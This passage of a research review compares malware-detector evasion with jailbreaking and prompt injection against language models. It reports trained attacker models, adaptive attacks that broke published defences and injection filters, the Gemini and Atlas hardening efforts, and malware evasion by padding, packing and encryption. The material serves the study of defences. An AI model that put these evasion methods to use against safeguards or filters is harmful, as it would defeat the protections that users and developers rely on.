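Training can also make an attacker worse against targets it did not train on. MAGIC, an earlier method without the reward for variety, produced an attacker that averaged 43.9% on the four models halfway through training and 14.3% at the end, well below the untrained attacker. By then its attacks covered 46% of the classes, compared with 88% for the attacker that Yu and colleagues trained. Similarly, in the malware test, random edits evaded commercial antivirus more often than a trained agent's edits did. In both cases the agent had trained on one target and was tested on others. The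 language model result supports the suspicion that the malware agent had settled on too few kinds of edit.

Newer closed models were much harder to jailbreak. Yu and colleagues tried 320 harmful requests on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. With one attempt per request, their trained attacker succeeded 1.9% of the time on Claude and 3.8% on GPT-5.5, compared with 0% and 1.9% for the untrained attacker. They then used the trained attacker in four existing search programs that make repeated attempts. Its success rate rose to between 7.8% and 15.0% on Claude and between 11.9% and 20.9% on GPT-5.5, and it beat the untrained attacker in all eight tests. An input filter rejected the most blatant prompts before they reached GPT-5.5, so the success rates there are lower than they would be against the model alone.

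Yu and colleagues argue that the attacker's lead widened under repeated attempts because it had learned a broad range of strategies, not one memorised phrasing. The contrast with MAGIC is better evidence that variety matters, because repeated attempts widen almost any small lead. If two attackers succeed on 1.9% and 3.8% of independent attempts, their chances of succeeding at least once in five attempts are about 9% and 18%, so the lead grows from about 2 points to 8 or 9 even if their strategies are equally varied.

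These results show that a trained attacker can transfer to closed models, but not that it transfers better than its finished prompts. To test that, researchers would have to try both the attacker and its finished prompts on the same targets, as McFadden and colleagues did with Android apps. If the malware findings carry over, the attacker would outperform the prompts if it had several attempts, and much of its lead would come from the attempts themselves.

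### What a blocklist can stop

A blocklist rejects anything that matches a known malicious file or prompt, but it doesn't change the policy that generated it. How much blocking helps depends on how much work the attacker needs to do to produce a replacement. REPLICANT needed only 7.4 queries per app on average, so blocking one of its finished apps undoes very little work. The automated search against Anthropic's filters needed about 660,000 queries to produce one reusable text. Blocking that text could undo far more work, unless a small change to the wording makes it effective again.

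Blocklists are also useful against people who copy jailbreaks and cannot make their own. A finished prompt that works on many models is valuable to them and is also the easiest kind to list. But anyone can reword a prompt, just as malware authors can change a byte, so a blocklist needs to recognise close variants to be of much use.

Since attacks on strong models tend to work on weak ones, a list of prompts that beat the most robust model should be very useful to developers of weaker models. A list from a weak model will contain many prompts that a robust model already refuses. The same asymmetry suggests a way to catch prompts that are on no list. If jailbreaks of large models also work on small ones, a provider could try a suspicious prompt on a small model first and check whether the reply is harmful. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates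 whether jailbreaks transfer in this way and whether defenders can use this.

If policies transfer better than their outputs, developers also have more reason to protect a trained attacker than a list of its prompts. Yu and colleagues published their defending model and training code but withheld the attacker, and they share its unedited prompts only under an agreement. These restrictions slow misuse but do not prevent it, because anyone with enough computing power can use the code to train another attacker.

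## Retraining detectors and language models on known attacks

Unlike a blocklist, adversarial training changes the detector or language model itself. The defender attacks the model, adds the successful attacks to the training data with the correct labels, and trains the model again. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared this with two other defences for malware detectors. Distillation, which trains a second model on the outputs of the first, had almost no benefit and made some attacks more successful. An ensemble, which combines the votes of several models, helped against ordinary evasive malware but not against files altered to fool it. Only adversarial training made the detector much harder to evade, and it worked best against the attacks used in training.

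### The min-max objective

Adversarial training tries to solve

minᵩ E[ max *L*(*f*ᵩ(*x*′), *y*) ], where *x*′ can be any file in Δ(*x*).

Here *x* is a training file and *y* is its correct label, malicious or harmless. Δ(*x*) is the set of files an attacker could make from *x* with the permitted edits, and *x*′ is one of them. The detector *f* has adjustable numbers, φ, and the loss *L* measures how far its output for *x*′ is from *y*. The inner max picks the *x*′ with the highest loss, E averages that loss over the training files, and the outer min adjusts φ to make the average as small as possible.

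Suppose a detector gives a malicious file a score of 0.95, and three alternative permitted edits would lower the score to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The inner step selects the third edit, and training adjusts the detector until that version of the file also scores high. Nobody can try every edit, so the defender runs an attack to search for edits that lower the score. If the attack finds only the version that scores 0.7, the detector trains on that one, and the version that scores 0.2 may still get through.

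*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) built the search for the worst edits into the training of a malware detector. Earlier researchers had attacked a finished detector and then retrained it on the results. Their method finds the worst edits for the detector's old parameters φ, but retraining changes φ, so a different edit may then be the worst.

### The 2018 ransomware test

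Anderson and colleagues retrained their detector only once. While training on ransomware, their agent had produced 1,543 altered files that evaded detection. They added these to the detector's 100,000 training files, retrained it and ran the same agent on the 200 ransomware files they had held back. The evasion rate fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of at most eight files, which chance could explain. The agent had trained against the old detector, and a new agent trained against the retrained one might have evaded it more often.

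The researchers were also cautious because their editing library left traces in the files it changed, such as unusual section names, and the detector used section names as evidence. It may therefore have learned to recognise files edited with that library rather than malicious files. It could then miss malware edited with a different tool and block harmless programs edited with the library.

### Training on working programs

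*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) used three attacks to harden a malware detector, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. One attack moves pieces of code to another part of the file, one replaces instructions with equivalent ones, and one adds bytes that the program never executes. All three had full access to the detector. Half the files in each training batch were altered, to balance ordinary accuracy against resistance to attack.

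The files available for alteration included 31,421 harmless programs and 69,743 malicious ones. Traces of the editing tool could therefore appear in both classes, which should reduce the problem Anderson and colleagues described.

Lucas and colleagues tested the hardened detectors on 100 malicious files held out from training, with the threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate. In the best cases, training on an attack cut its success rate from 90% to 5% for attacks that move code, from 26% to 6% for those that replace instructions, and from 84% to 30% for those that add bytes.

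Training on random edits of the same kinds hardly helped, even though random edits can evade many detectors. Training on randomly moved code lowered the matching attack's success from 90% to 78%, whereas training on code moved by the attack itself lowered it to 13%.

Training helped even when the training attacks were weaker than the test attacks, which could make up to 200 passes over each file. Training on single-pass attacks cut the success rate of attacks that move code to 30%, and training on ten-pass attacks cut it to 9%. Using fewer passes is useful because producing the altered files takes a lot of computation. Even with these shortcuts, a training run took between one and ten days on more than 140 parallel workers.

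Some of the protection carried over to other attacks. Training on moved code lowered the success rate of attacks that replace instructions from 26% to about 15%, and of attacks that add bytes from 84% to about 65%. A detector trained on all three attacks caught 49% of files altered with unseen edits from the MAB-Malware toolkit, compared with 23% for the original detector.

Hardening also made the detector worse at catching unaltered malware. The original detector caught 96.1% of it at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Training on moved code reduced this to about 95%, training on all three attacks to 91.2%, and training on added bytes to 90.1%. Training on larger amounts of added bytes reduced it to 17%, and because the detector's threshold also had to change, attacks became more successful.

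### Training on edits an attacker can really make

In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) hardened a model used in a well-known commercial antivirus product. The model classifies a program using a sandbox report of the program's behaviour, including the files it opened and the system functions it used. An agent trained by reinforcement learning could add entries to the report or replace certain names, but could not remove any action the program needs to perform.

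In each of 15 rounds, the researchers trained the agent, collected its altered reports and retrained the detector on old and new reports together. For the final test, they trained a new agent from scratch, since an old one may miss weaknesses that remain in the retrained detector. Agents were limited to either 1,000 or 2,000 changes, though an average report had about 1,000 entries. The evasion rate fell from 73.8% to 0% with the smaller limit and from 80.2% to 1.6% with the larger. Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at about 99%.

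They also tried standard adversarial training, which follows the gradient without checking whether a real program could produce the altered report. The new agents still succeeded about 72% of the time. Lucas and colleagues had tried a similar shortcut, which changes influential bytes without keeping the program intact. It lowered the success of their three attacks by 16 to 36 percentage points, but it reduced detection more than training on the attacks themselves did. Training on unrealistic examples may help a little, but both studies found that realistic edits worked better.

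The hardened model's explanations suggest why the method worked. The version that sorts malware into families came to rely most on the system functions a program uses, the only kind of entry the agent could add to but not replace. It had shifted from details an attacker can change, such as file names, to evidence the malware can't easily hide.

The near-zero evasion rates apply only to the edits the researchers allowed. Someone who rewrote the malware's source code could change its behaviour in other ways. The researchers edited the reports directly, which took 45 hours, because running every altered program would have taken about seven years. They checked by hand in only a few cases that programs could produce such changes. This shortcut is available to defenders but not to attackers, who need a program that runs.

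### One round of retraining or several

Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, compared retraining a detector once with retraining it repeatedly. They wrote the min-max objective as a bilevel problem, in which the defender chooses a detector knowing that the attacker will then choose the best edits against it. They approximated the solution by repeatedly attacking the current detector with MAB-Malware and then retraining it on all the attacks found so far. The table shows the evasion rate for each malware family.

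| Malware family | No retraining | Retrained once | Retrained repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

One round of adversarial training was enough for most Mokes files but did almost nothing against DCRat. The attacker found 155 new evasive DCRat files in each of three successive rounds, and none after that. A defender who had stopped early would have concluded that adversarial training does not work.

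These tests were small. Each family had only 250 malicious files, split among training, tuning and testing, and the percentages are consistent with test sets of about 50. Zero evasions in 50 files is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 6%. The 1.9% for Strab is probably one file out of 53. The average number of queries per successful evasion on Strab rose from 31 to 3,118, but the second figure probably comes from that same file. The fall from 90% to zero for DCRat is too large for chance to explain, but it covers only one type of detector and one attacker, which used the same kinds of edits in training and testing.

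### Hardening with REPLICANT

McFadden and colleagues tested repeated hardening against more than one attacker, using seven Android detectors. Since defenders have full access to their own detectors, they gave REPLICANT the score as well as the verdict. This version submits the app after every added code fragment and earns

reward = 5 × (*score before* − *score after*),

so a fragment that lowers the malware score from 0.9 to 0.7 earns one point. Each of 15 rounds trained a new attacker from scratch. Every different evasive app that it produced along the way, including its early and clumsy ones, went into the detector's training data. With a fixed amount of attacker training, new examples almost ran out after five rounds, so the researchers doubled the amount every five rounds.

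For comparison, they hardened the same detectors with the greedy Android attack from Pierazzi and colleagues, which picks fragments by how much each lowers the score. They then tested both sets of detectors against both attacks.

| Attack used in hardening | Evasion by REPLICANT | Evasion by the greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Detectors hardened with the greedy attack were over six times more vulnerable to REPLICANT than detectors hardened with REPLICANT. They were also more vulnerable to the greedy attack, so training on the same attack does not fully explain the difference. McFadden and colleagues attribute it to how varied the attacks were. The greedy attack always makes the same choices for the same app and concentrates on a few fragments, while a learning agent tries many combinations. The agent's long training may also have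 produced more examples, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

Hardening failed in some cases that are hidden in the averages. HCC, a neural network, let through 51.2% of the greedy attack's apps after hardening with REPLICANT, slightly more than the 46.6% after hardening with the greedy attack. Hardening a simple linear detector with the greedy attack did not help, and both attacks still evaded it at least 99.9% of the time.

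Hardening also made the detectors worse at ordinary detection at first. McFadden and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct. In the first month of testing, the average score fell from 80.4 to 74.8 after hardening with REPLICANT and to 77.3 after hardening with the greedy attack. One detector dropped from 78.7 to 60.8. Over three years, however, the detectors hardened with REPLICANT averaged 29.5, compared with 26.7 for the originals. Training on altered malware seems to have helped a little with later malware, though all these detectors performed poorly by then.

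### New edits and monthly updates

To test what happens when attackers find new edits, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using only half of the code fragments. REPLICANT, limited to the same half, evaded them 8.7% of the time. The researchers then gave REPLICANT the remaining fragments in five steps. With the full set, it evaded the detectors 91.3% of the time, close to the 96.1% rate against detectors hardened with the greedy attack.

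The new fragments were also pieces of harmless code, collected in the same way, so the kind of attack was the same. The detectors had evidently learned to discount the particular features they were trained on, not transplanted code in general. The low evasion rates in the earlier tests therefore depend on the defender having the attacker's complete list of edits.

Routine updates also weakened the protection. McFadden and colleagues simulated the updates operators make to keep up with drift by adding 400 newly labelled apps a month, chosen because the detector was unsure about them. The table shows averages over three years.

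| Detector | F1 score | Evasion, attacker that sees scores | Evasion, label-only attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Original, updated monthly | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, then updated monthly | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardened, with new attacks in each update | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Updating the detectors restored much of their accuracy, but attackers could again evade them about a fifth of the time. Running one round of attacks on each month's new malware and including the results in the update prevented nearly all of this evasion.

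The attackers in this test did not learn anything new as the detectors changed, which probably explains why they evaded the hardened detectors only 0.1% of the time, when freshly trained attackers had done so 9.9% of the time. The test shows that updates can undo hardening, but the 0.6% in the last row is not an estimate of how often a new attacker would evade the updated detectors.

### Refusal training in the same terms

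The min-max objective also describes what developers want from refusal training. For a language model, *x* is a harmful request, *y* is a refusal, and Δ(*x*) contains every rewording that still asks for the same thing. Basic refusal training skips the inner search and trains the model on harmful requests roughly as people ordinarily write them. Adding known jailbreaks to the training data resembles the single round of retraining in 2018. Running a new attack after each round of training would resemble the hardening with REPLICANT.

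For prompt injection, *x* is a user's task and a document containing planted instructions, and *y* is an answer that completes the task and ignores those instructions. In both cases the defender has no complete list of what belongs in Δ(*x*). The malware results therefore suggest that training on a fixed set of attacks will fail against adapted ones, and that repeated training will do better but won't stop every attack.

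### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested the first of these expectations on twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Some defences add protective instructions to the prompt, some train the model on attacks, some filter inputs or outputs, and some use a test meant to be hidden from the attacker.

The original evaluations had mostly used fixed collections of old attacks, or standard automated attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks from four families:

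- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to calculate which changes to the text should help. The researchers found these unreliable for language.
- Reinforcement learning attacks train a language model to write better attacks from the scores its earlier ones received.
- Search attacks keep a pool of prompts, have a language model vary the best ones, and repeat.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with over 500 participants.

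Each automated attack runs in a loop that proposes candidates, scores them, selects the best and updates the method for proposing the next ones. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. They checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had merely fooled an automated judge. They mostly followed each defence's original test, so the success rates show whether a defence broke but cannot be used to rank the defences.

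Three of the twelve defences had trained the model on attacks. One of them, Circuit Breakers, targets jailbreaks, and the reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 100% of the time. The other two, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, target prompt injection. The reinforcement learning attack beat StruQ in every case tested, usually by using text that looked like instructions from the system. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

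This result is similar to the DCRat result but more extreme. In both cases, an attacker could beat the model nearly every time, even after it was trained on attacks found in advance. Nasr and colleagues draw the same lesson from earlier work on image classifiers, where training gave real protection only when the attack search ran during training, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. The experiment had no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much the attacking agents had learned.

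Including an attacker in training does not guarantee success either. Data Sentinel, one of the defences with a hidden test, uses a detector trained with a min-max objective to catch adapted injections. The reinforcement learning attack still made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. It redefined the task in terms that the detector did not recognise as a change. As with the new code fragments on Android, the training had not covered what the attacker did.

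### Adversarial training of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist planted instructions. In the tests, the user asks for a summary of an e-mail or calendar event in which an attacker has hidden text meant to make the model send out private information. An attack succeeds only if the model correctly calls the function that sends the information.

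The team wrote many realistic conversations involving different tools and kinds of private data, then used automated attacks to generate thousands of successful injections for them. To get good training responses, the team added a warning to the prompt and kept only the responses that did the user's task and ignored the injection. They trained the model on the conversations paired with these responses and also applied reinforcement learning. The training data included the e-mail function, but the team held back the calendar function for testing.

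The attack success rate on 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. None of the five tools in these prompts had appeared in the adversarial training, so the protection carried over to new tools. Shi and colleagues write that they would have wrongly concluded that the new model was highly robust if they had stopped there. They went on to run three attacks afresh on Gemini 2.5, each designed to extract a passport number.

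| Attack | E-mail: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, in which a language model keeps rewriting the injection | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic, which also writes natural language | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search, which adds random-looking text | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average success rate over the six tests fell from 89.4% to 42.1%. Much of the drop came from Beam Search. For the two attacks that write natural language, the average fell only from about 91% to 62%. An attacker can choose the best method available, so the figures for TAP matter most. TAP still succeeded more than half the time with e-mail and nearly always with the calendar.

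TAP had higher success on the calendar, but the other two attacks' success fell further there than on e-mail, so the training does not seem to have protected only the function it included. However, holding back a function is a milder test than giving the attacker new edits, because an injection may use the same persuasion whichever function it targets.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made the natural-language attacks harder to resist, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better. They found no noticeable loss in general ability, and the new model matched other leading models in a public ranking based on user preferences. They tested the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

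### A trained attacker for the Atlas browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a training loop closer to REPLICANT's. Atlas is a browser in which ChatGPT can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections against this agent. Before committing to an attack, this attacker model can try it in a simulator, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise it several times.

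That record gives the company's attacker much more feedback than a pass-or-fail verdict, and outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning. This gives the defender an advantage like the one McFadden and colleagues used when they let REPLICANT see scores. In one demonstration, a planted e-mail made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's tests with human attackers or in outside reports.

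OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that currently work, and by December 2025 it had released one to all Atlas users. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. It published no attack success rates from before or after the retraining, so this is evidence that a company can run this retraining loop on a real product, but not of how much protection the loop gives. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

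### How far the malware pattern repeats

The first expectation from malware is well supported. Training on known attacks makes those attacks much less successful, but attackers who adapt regain most or all of their earlier success. A low success rate on a fixed collection of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a language model is robust. This applies to newer systems such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood FAR.AI's mostly public jailbreaks. The test did not show whether refusal training or filters stopped the attacks.

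None of these language model results match the near-zero evasion rates seen after many rounds of malware hardening. Gemini improved, but the best attacker against it still succeeded at least half the time. One reason may be that the malware researchers fixed the list of edits in advance and gave it to both attacker and defender. When McFadden and colleagues dropped that condition, evasion rose from 8.7% to 91.3%. An attacker who writes free text always has some wording available that the training did not include. The Android experiment with new fragments is therefore probably a better guide to jailbreak agents than the one that brought evasion below 10%.

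Language models may still generalise better than these Android detectors did. A detector that uses a list of yes-or-no features cannot match an unfamiliar fragment to a familiar one that serves the same purpose, whereas a language model can in principle recognise the same request in new words. Researchers could test this by training a new jailbreak agent in each of 15 rounds, withholding some kinds of rewording throughout, and then letting a final agent use them. If the final agent's success rate stayed low, the most pessimistic prediction from the malware results would have been wrong.

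None of these language model studies measured the effect of routine updates. Developers regularly retrain their models for reasons unrelated to security, such as improving coding ability, and the Android results suggest that this could undo some of the protection without anyone noticing. Rerunning an old set of attacks after each update would reveal some of the lost protection, and training a new attacker would reveal more. Developers could then include the new attacker's successful attacks in the next update, as in the only Android set-up that kept both its accuracy and its resistance to attack.

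## Filters that judge a file or a prompt

Adversarial training protects a detector mainly against edits like the ones in its training data. Some malware researchers have instead designed detectors that no edit of a given type can fool, including edits nobody has thought of yet. This guarantee follows from how the detector computes its score. But it covers only certain kinds or sizes of edit, and the design makes the detector less accurate.

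### Scores that can only rise

A detector is monotonic if adding features to a file never lowers its score *f*:

if *x*′ ≥ *x* in every feature, then *f*(*x*′) ≥ *f*(*x*).

Padding a malicious file with harmless content works against ordinary detectors because they treat such content as evidence that the file is safe. For example, a detector might add up a weight for each feature and block any file with a total of 4 or more. A malicious file with two suspicious features, weighted 3 and 2, has a total of 5 and is blocked. If the attacker adds three features that are common in harmless software, each weighted −0.5, the total falls to 3.5 and the file passes with its harmful code intact. A monotonic detector has no negative weights, so adding features cannot lower the total below 5.

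In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) built such detectors by forbidding negative weights during training. One was a version of MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. The attacker had full access to the model and could append an unused section of any size to each of 1,000 malicious files. The attack evaded the ordinary MalConv 95.4% of the time and the constrained version 0.6% of the time. A simpler detector, which looks for particular six-byte sequences, missed every file once the attacker had added the 41 most harmless-looking sequences, but its constrained version was immune to this attack.

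In theory the 0.6% should have been zero. MalConv pads every short file to a fixed length with a special value, and it had learned to count this padding as slight evidence of malware. Appended bytes replaced some of the padding, so the attacker removed a feature as well as adding some. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites later studies in which appended content also fooled the constrained MalConv.

The guarantee therefore holds only if additions cannot lower any of the features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that histograms usually don't meet this condition. If a histogram records each byte value's share of a file, adding more of one value lowers the shares of the others.

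The other gap is that attackers can remove malicious features. Microsoft explains in a description of these models that attackers must do this if they can't win by adding clean features. They can do it against a static detector by packing the file.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same constraint to dynamic detection. Each new line in the log of a program's behaviour can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious but never lower it, so adding harmless-looking activity doesn't help the program evade detection.

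### The price of ignoring harmless evidence

A monotonic detector can't use evidence that a file is harmless. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious app and a few more, it must score at least as high, so any threshold that blocks the malicious app also blocks the harmless one.

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) measured the loss on more than a million programs. Their monotonic detector caught 62% of later malware at a false positive rate of 1%. That detection rate was about 13% below an unrestricted detector's, a difference they called "the cost of security". The accuracy of Fleshman's constrained MalConv fell from 94.1% to 89.4%, mostly because it caught 88.8% of malicious files where the original caught 97.2%.

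*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proves that every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotonic one applied to suitably processed features. Changing only the classifier therefore can't avoid the drawback of monotonicity, but better features may reduce it. In November 2026, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro tried better features in *More Is Never Less*, with an Android malware detector called MalSets.

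Most Android detectors use a fixed list of about 10,000 features chosen during training. A typical app in the researchers' collection had fewer than a third of its features on that list. MalSets instead uses a general text encoder, a model that turns any text into numbers, so it can handle features that are new since training, such as a recent web address. A small network converts each feature into 200 values, and MalSets keeps the largest value in each of the 200 positions across all features. An added feature can raise a maximum but never lower it. MalSets then adds up the maxima with non-negative weights.

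Herzog and colleagues tested detectors on Google Play apps from mid-2022 to the end of 2024. They used five attacks that could each insert up to 100 fragments of harmless code, including one with full access to the detector. None evaded a monotonic detector. The table shows how much the monotonicity constraint lowered F1 without an attack.

| Kind of detector | F1, unconstrained | F1, monotonic | Share lost |
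|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network with a fixed feature list | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

The richer features explain part of the improvement. With the fixed list, 32% of malicious apps had features that a harmless app could match in full, so the two could not be told apart. With every feature included, the figure was 3%.

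Whether the constraint is worth losing a fifth of the F1 score depends on how many malware authors attack the detector. In another test, the attacker altered every malicious app, while the operator labelled 400 apps a month, including altered ones, and updated the detector. The F1 score of the unconstrained version of MalSets fell from 48.1 to 36.7, or to 30.3 when the attacker kept editing each app until the detector's confidence was too high for the app to be selected for labelling. MalSets stayed at 38.4. If the fall were proportional to the share of malware altered, attackers would have to alter between 55% and 85% of all malware, depending on the attack, before MalSets scored higher than the unconstrained version. The guarantee also covers only malware that the detector already catches, and it misses a good deal at these low scores.

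### Certificates from random deletion

A monotonic detector withstands additions of any size but has no general protection against removals. Randomized smoothing protects against additions, removals and replacements, but only small ones. A smoothed detector makes many randomly damaged copies of a file, classifies each copy and decides by vote. The damage erases a small edit from many of the copies, so the edit can change only some of the votes.

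In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) damaged the copies by deleting each byte with probability *p*. Suppose that a share μ of the copies of a malicious file get the verdict "malicious", and the attacker then changes *r* bytes. With probability *p*ʳ the deletion removes every changed byte, and the classifier sees only what it might have seen before the attack. The attacker can influence only the remaining copies, so the share of "malicious" votes is still at least

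μ − (1 − *p*ʳ).

The verdict stands as long as this is at least one half, which gives the largest *r* that the method can guarantee:

*r* = log(1.5 − μ) / log *p*, rounded down.

The setting with the best balance deleted 99.5% of the bytes. If every copy of a file gets the verdict "malicious", μ is 1 and *r* is 138 bytes, but *r* falls to 101 bytes if only 90% of the copies get that verdict.

This number is the file's certificate. It guarantees that no change of up to *r* bytes can reverse the verdict, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector and has unlimited computing power. It doesn't guarantee that the original verdict was right. The detector can't try every possible copy, so it estimates μ from a sample of about a thousand, which gives the certificate a small chance of error that the operator chooses.

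Smoothing lowered ordinary accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5% on the main collection of files. For 91% of files, the verdict was correct and certified against changes of up to 128 bytes. The median certificate was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file's size. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median to 688 bytes but lowered accuracy to 83.7%.

Certificates of this size would be an improvement over signatures. Huang and colleagues ran a public set of signature rules on a sample of programs and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. The single-byte changes that evaded some commercial products would also fall within the limit. But evasion agents often add far more than 128 bytes. Four of the six published attacks they tried made changes well beyond what the method could certify. Smoothing still had the lowest attack success rates for four of the six, but for changes too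 large to certify, this is only a test result, which a better attack could overturn.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that scattered random noise is a poor fit for malware, because attackers put their additions in a few places. It proposes classifying separate chunks of the file and putting the verdicts to a vote. If 80 of 100 chunks look malicious and the attacker's material touches 20 of them, at least 60 will still look malicious. This allows much larger edits, provided that they stay together. Huang and colleagues object to a similar design because many published attacks would break the assumption that edits stay together. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) moves smoothing from raw bytes to the features of Windows programs. It sorts these features into groups, then removes some and adds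 noise to others.

### A contest won by combining unlike detectors

In 2020 Microsoft ran a contest in which teams first built malware detectors and then tried to evade each other's. A detector had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless files and decide within five seconds. The attackers got 50 malicious files to alter and could see only whether a detector labelled each file malicious or harmless. The organisers ran the altered files to confirm that they still worked.

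*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning detector, which blocks a file if any one of its parts flags it, so an attacker has to get past all of them with the same file. Some parts check for signs of padding, such as data in gaps that are normally empty. Four sets of decision trees use different features or training years. The others are a monotonic model, a collection of signatures and a check for files that resemble ones already blocked. The monotonic model uses counts of byte patterns rather than their relative frequency, which padding would lower. It would have been too inaccurate as the only detector, but here it only has to catch malware that padding hides from the other parts.

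Of the working files that the five attackers submitted, 23% evaded the winning detector, compared with 58% for the runner-up and 94% for a standard research detector. Most of the successes came from one team, which got all 50 files through by wrapping each program in an encrypted package that unpacks itself when it runs. The winning detector never runs a file, so it couldn't examine the program inside. Another team signed its files with home-made certificates and got 18% of them through. A third used an automated search to add harmless content, and none of its files got through.

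The detector thus stopped the kind of attack that most evasion agents use but failed against one that bypassed the learned models. With so few entrants, the 23% depends on who happened to take part. If two more teams had used encryption, the figure would have been much higher.

Combining detectors this way also adds up their false alarms. If seven detectors each flag a different 0.2% of harmless files, the combined detector flags 1.4%, which exceeds the contest's limit. Each detector therefore needs a higher threshold than it would alone.

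### One million prompts and a hundred attacks

The contest's limits would be far too loose for a chatbot. A filter that catches 90% of hostile prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others has the same trouble as a malware detector with those rates. Out of a million prompts, 100 of them hostile, it raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

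Fewer than one flagged user in a hundred has done anything wrong, because attacks are rare. Catching the other ten hostile prompts would hardly change that proportion. Only a lower false positive rate helps, and with a given filter the operator gets that by raising the threshold.

Suppose the operator raises the threshold until the filter flags only 0.05% of harmless prompts, and it then catches 70% of hostile ones. The filter now produces 70 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so 12% of alarms are correct, but 30 attacks get through instead of 10.

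The higher threshold helps a persistent attacker even more. If a filter catches 90% of hostile prompts and each attempt is independent, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 65% of the time. If it catches 70%, that rises to 97%. An agent that learns also has less to learn, because a request that scores 0.95 needs only a small change to get below a threshold of 0.9, while a threshold of 0.5 would require lowering the score by almost half.

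Checking suspicious prompts a second time eases the conflict. In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, the first stage can use a low threshold because it only passes suspicious exchanges to a slower classifier and doesn't refuse any itself. On real traffic it passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. Out of a million, the slower classifier would check about 55,000 and refuse 500.

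### Prompt filters under adaptive attack

Four of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked were filters against prompt injection. Three of them, Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a Google product whose design is not public. An automated search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and over 90% of the time against the other three. Human attackers also produced 123 successful injections under the strictest setting.

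These rates are close to what evasion agents achieve against unprotected malware detectors, for a similar reason. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office instructions, with no obvious harm and no sign of an attempt to override the user. A filter that flagged them would also flag much genuine office text, and these filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences in the study. However, access to each filter's confidence score helped the search, and a commercial service can withhold that score.

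Nasr and colleagues report that stacking several filters didn't stop their attacks either. The winning detector in the 2020 contest also combined several parts, but those parts examined different things. Filters that read the same text and learned from similar examples are likely to miss the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

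### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's filters have a much better record. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype of the Constitutional Classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that worked on all ten of their questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausibly between about 3,200 and 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

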